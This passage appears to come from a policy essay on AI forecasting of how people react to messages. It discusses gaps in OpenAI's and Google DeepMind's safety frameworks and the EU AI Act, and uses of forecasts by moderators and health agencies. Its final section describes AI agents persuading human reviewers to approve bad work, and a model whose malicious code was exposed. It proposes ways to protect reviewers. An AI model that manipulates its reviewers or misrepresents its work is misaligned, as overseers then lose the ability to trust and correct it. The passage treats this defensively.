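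The newer Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, does include harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines this as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including using a model for influence operations or election interference. A covert campaign that used ChatGPT to choose its messages would probably meet this definition, even if people wrote every word. But OpenAI sets no risk levels for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three categories. It believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

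Preferring monitoring to testing before release makes some sense for forecasting, because the pattern of an account's activity might reveal who is asking for forecasts and why, which a test can't. But monitoring works only on models that OpenAI hosts, and only if its investigators look for requests to rank messages as well as requests to write them.

OpenAI's description of severe harm also fits persuasion badly. Its examples are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Suppose a campaign lowered the vaccination rate among 6 million older people by 1 percentage point, leaving 60,000 more of them unvaccinated, and vaccination would have saved one in every thousand of those 60,000. The campaign would have caused 60 deaths, but they would be spread over months and many towns, and nobody could identify which ones they were.

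### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind has kept manipulation among its most serious risks. In September 2025 it added a "critical capability level" for manipulation, a threshold at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines this level as the point at which people could misuse a model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", and would be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale by doing so.

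The phrase about interactions doesn't cover private forecasting, because someone who reads a leaflet that a model helped to choose has never interacted with the model. King also describes the threshold as exploratory and refers to direct interactions between people and AI. A model could therefore forecast human reactions better than any other model and still stay below the threshold.

In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels to catch significant risks earlier. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as AI research and misalignment, but not manipulation. Google says it may add more. A tracked level for manipulation could include forecasting without implying that a good forecaster is as dangerous as a model that can help build a weapon.

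### European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

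A campaign might use a model to rank leaflets, then print the one with the most effective lie. The lie may break other laws, but it would be hard to argue that an AI system had deceived the voters, because the model only ranked the leaflets. The ban could apply to a chatbot that chooses each reply by its predicted effect, if the replies were deceptive and harmful enough, because the forecast is then part of the system that talks to people.

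The Act's list of high-risk uses makes the gap more explicit. It includes AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but excludes systems whose output people aren't directly exposed to, such as tools for organising or optimising a campaign from an administrative or logistical point of view. A campaign could argue that this exclusion covers a tool that ranks messages, though a regulator could reply that choosing what voters will read is more than logistics.

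The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to covering forecasts. Developers who sign this voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories have to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which probably explains why that category returned to OpenAI's documents. The Code's description of this risk covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and includes personalised targeting as well as persuasion and deception. Predicting who will respond to which message is a large part of targeting, so a developer would struggle to argue that forecasting is irrelevant. But the Code leaves developers largely free to choose how they assess the risk, and a company can limit its tests to conversation.

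The simplest improvement would be for the European Commission to ask signatories to report how well their models forecast the effects of messages. A ban on private forecasting would be a mistake, because authorities couldn't enforce it against someone using an open-weight model at home, and it would stop health agencies, charities and ordinary political parties from doing something harmless. Governments can more easily act against what a campaign publishes, for example by punishing fraud and hidden foreign funding, whether or not a model helped choose the words.

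### Finding harmful posts and testing corrections

A platform can use the same forecasts to decide which posts its moderators check first. Suppose it has 1,000 posts about a vaccine and time to check 50. If predicted and actual harm correlate at 0.49, as in the test on anti-vaccination posts, the 50 posts predicted to be most harmful will on average be about 1 standard deviation more harmful than the average post. With perfect forecasts, they would be about 2 standard deviations more harmful.

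The platform can also measure exactly how many people see each post, which a forecaster doesn't know. A post that lowers vaccination by 1 point among a million readers does 20 times as much harm as one that lowers it by 5 points among 10,000. Reach varies so much between posts that it will often matter more than the forecast.

Moderators should use predicted harm only to choose which posts to check, because it doesn't measure whether a post is true. An accurate report of a rare side effect may put more people off a vaccine than a lie about microchips. Automatically removing the posts with the highest predicted harm would delete some of the most important true information about the vaccine, and would give a government that did it an efficient tool for censorship.

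Health agencies and election officials can also use forecasts to choose between drafts of a correction. If a false story about closed polling stations spreads on the morning of an election, officials can't wait a day for a survey, but they can get a forecast within minutes. They could publish the draft with the best forecast and replace it if early results from real people favoured another. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* (2026) describes a related tool that "pre-bunks" election rumours in real time by giving accurate information to voters who may be susceptible to false claims.

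Defenders such as health agencies can test their messages on people openly, so they gain less than attackers do from simulating responses in secret. But defenders lose less by sticking to the facts. Requiring GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments greatly weakened its case for conspiracy theories but hardly weakened its case against them.

### Protecting human reviewers

People who supervise AI systems are also targets of persuasion. A reviewer may have to approve an agent's code, judge whether its plan is safe or rate its answers, and the agent often writes the explanation the reviewer reads. If training rewards approval, the agent may learn which explanations get work accepted, whether or not the work is good.

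The best protection is for reviewers to check the work itself. A student exposed Mythos 5's malicious code this way, by running it in isolation. An organisation can make this routine by having one person discuss the work with the agent and a second person decide whether to accept it after seeing only the work and the test results.

Organisations can also limit how the agent communicates. In the expert trials, AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when the researchers restricted the length and speed of its replies. A short written explanation, with time to read it, gives a reviewer a better chance of thinking of objections than a long live conversation. Organisations can also withhold reviewers' names and past decisions from the agent, and rotate reviewers, so that it can't adapt to one person's habits. However, rotated reviewers know less about the project and may miss faults that a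 regular reviewer would catch.

An organisation could run an experiment to test whether an agent's explanations mislead its reviewers. It could plant known faults in some of the work and randomly assign reviewers to see the work alone or with the agent's explanation. If reviewers catch 80% of the faults without the explanation and 65% with it, the explanation is making their reviews worse. About 135 reviews of faulty work in each group would be enough to detect a difference of that size. The organisation should also include sound work, because an explanation that helps reviewers recognise good work might be worth keeping in a shorter form. It should repeat the experiment when it adopts a new model, which may be better both at explaining its work and at getting bad work approved.
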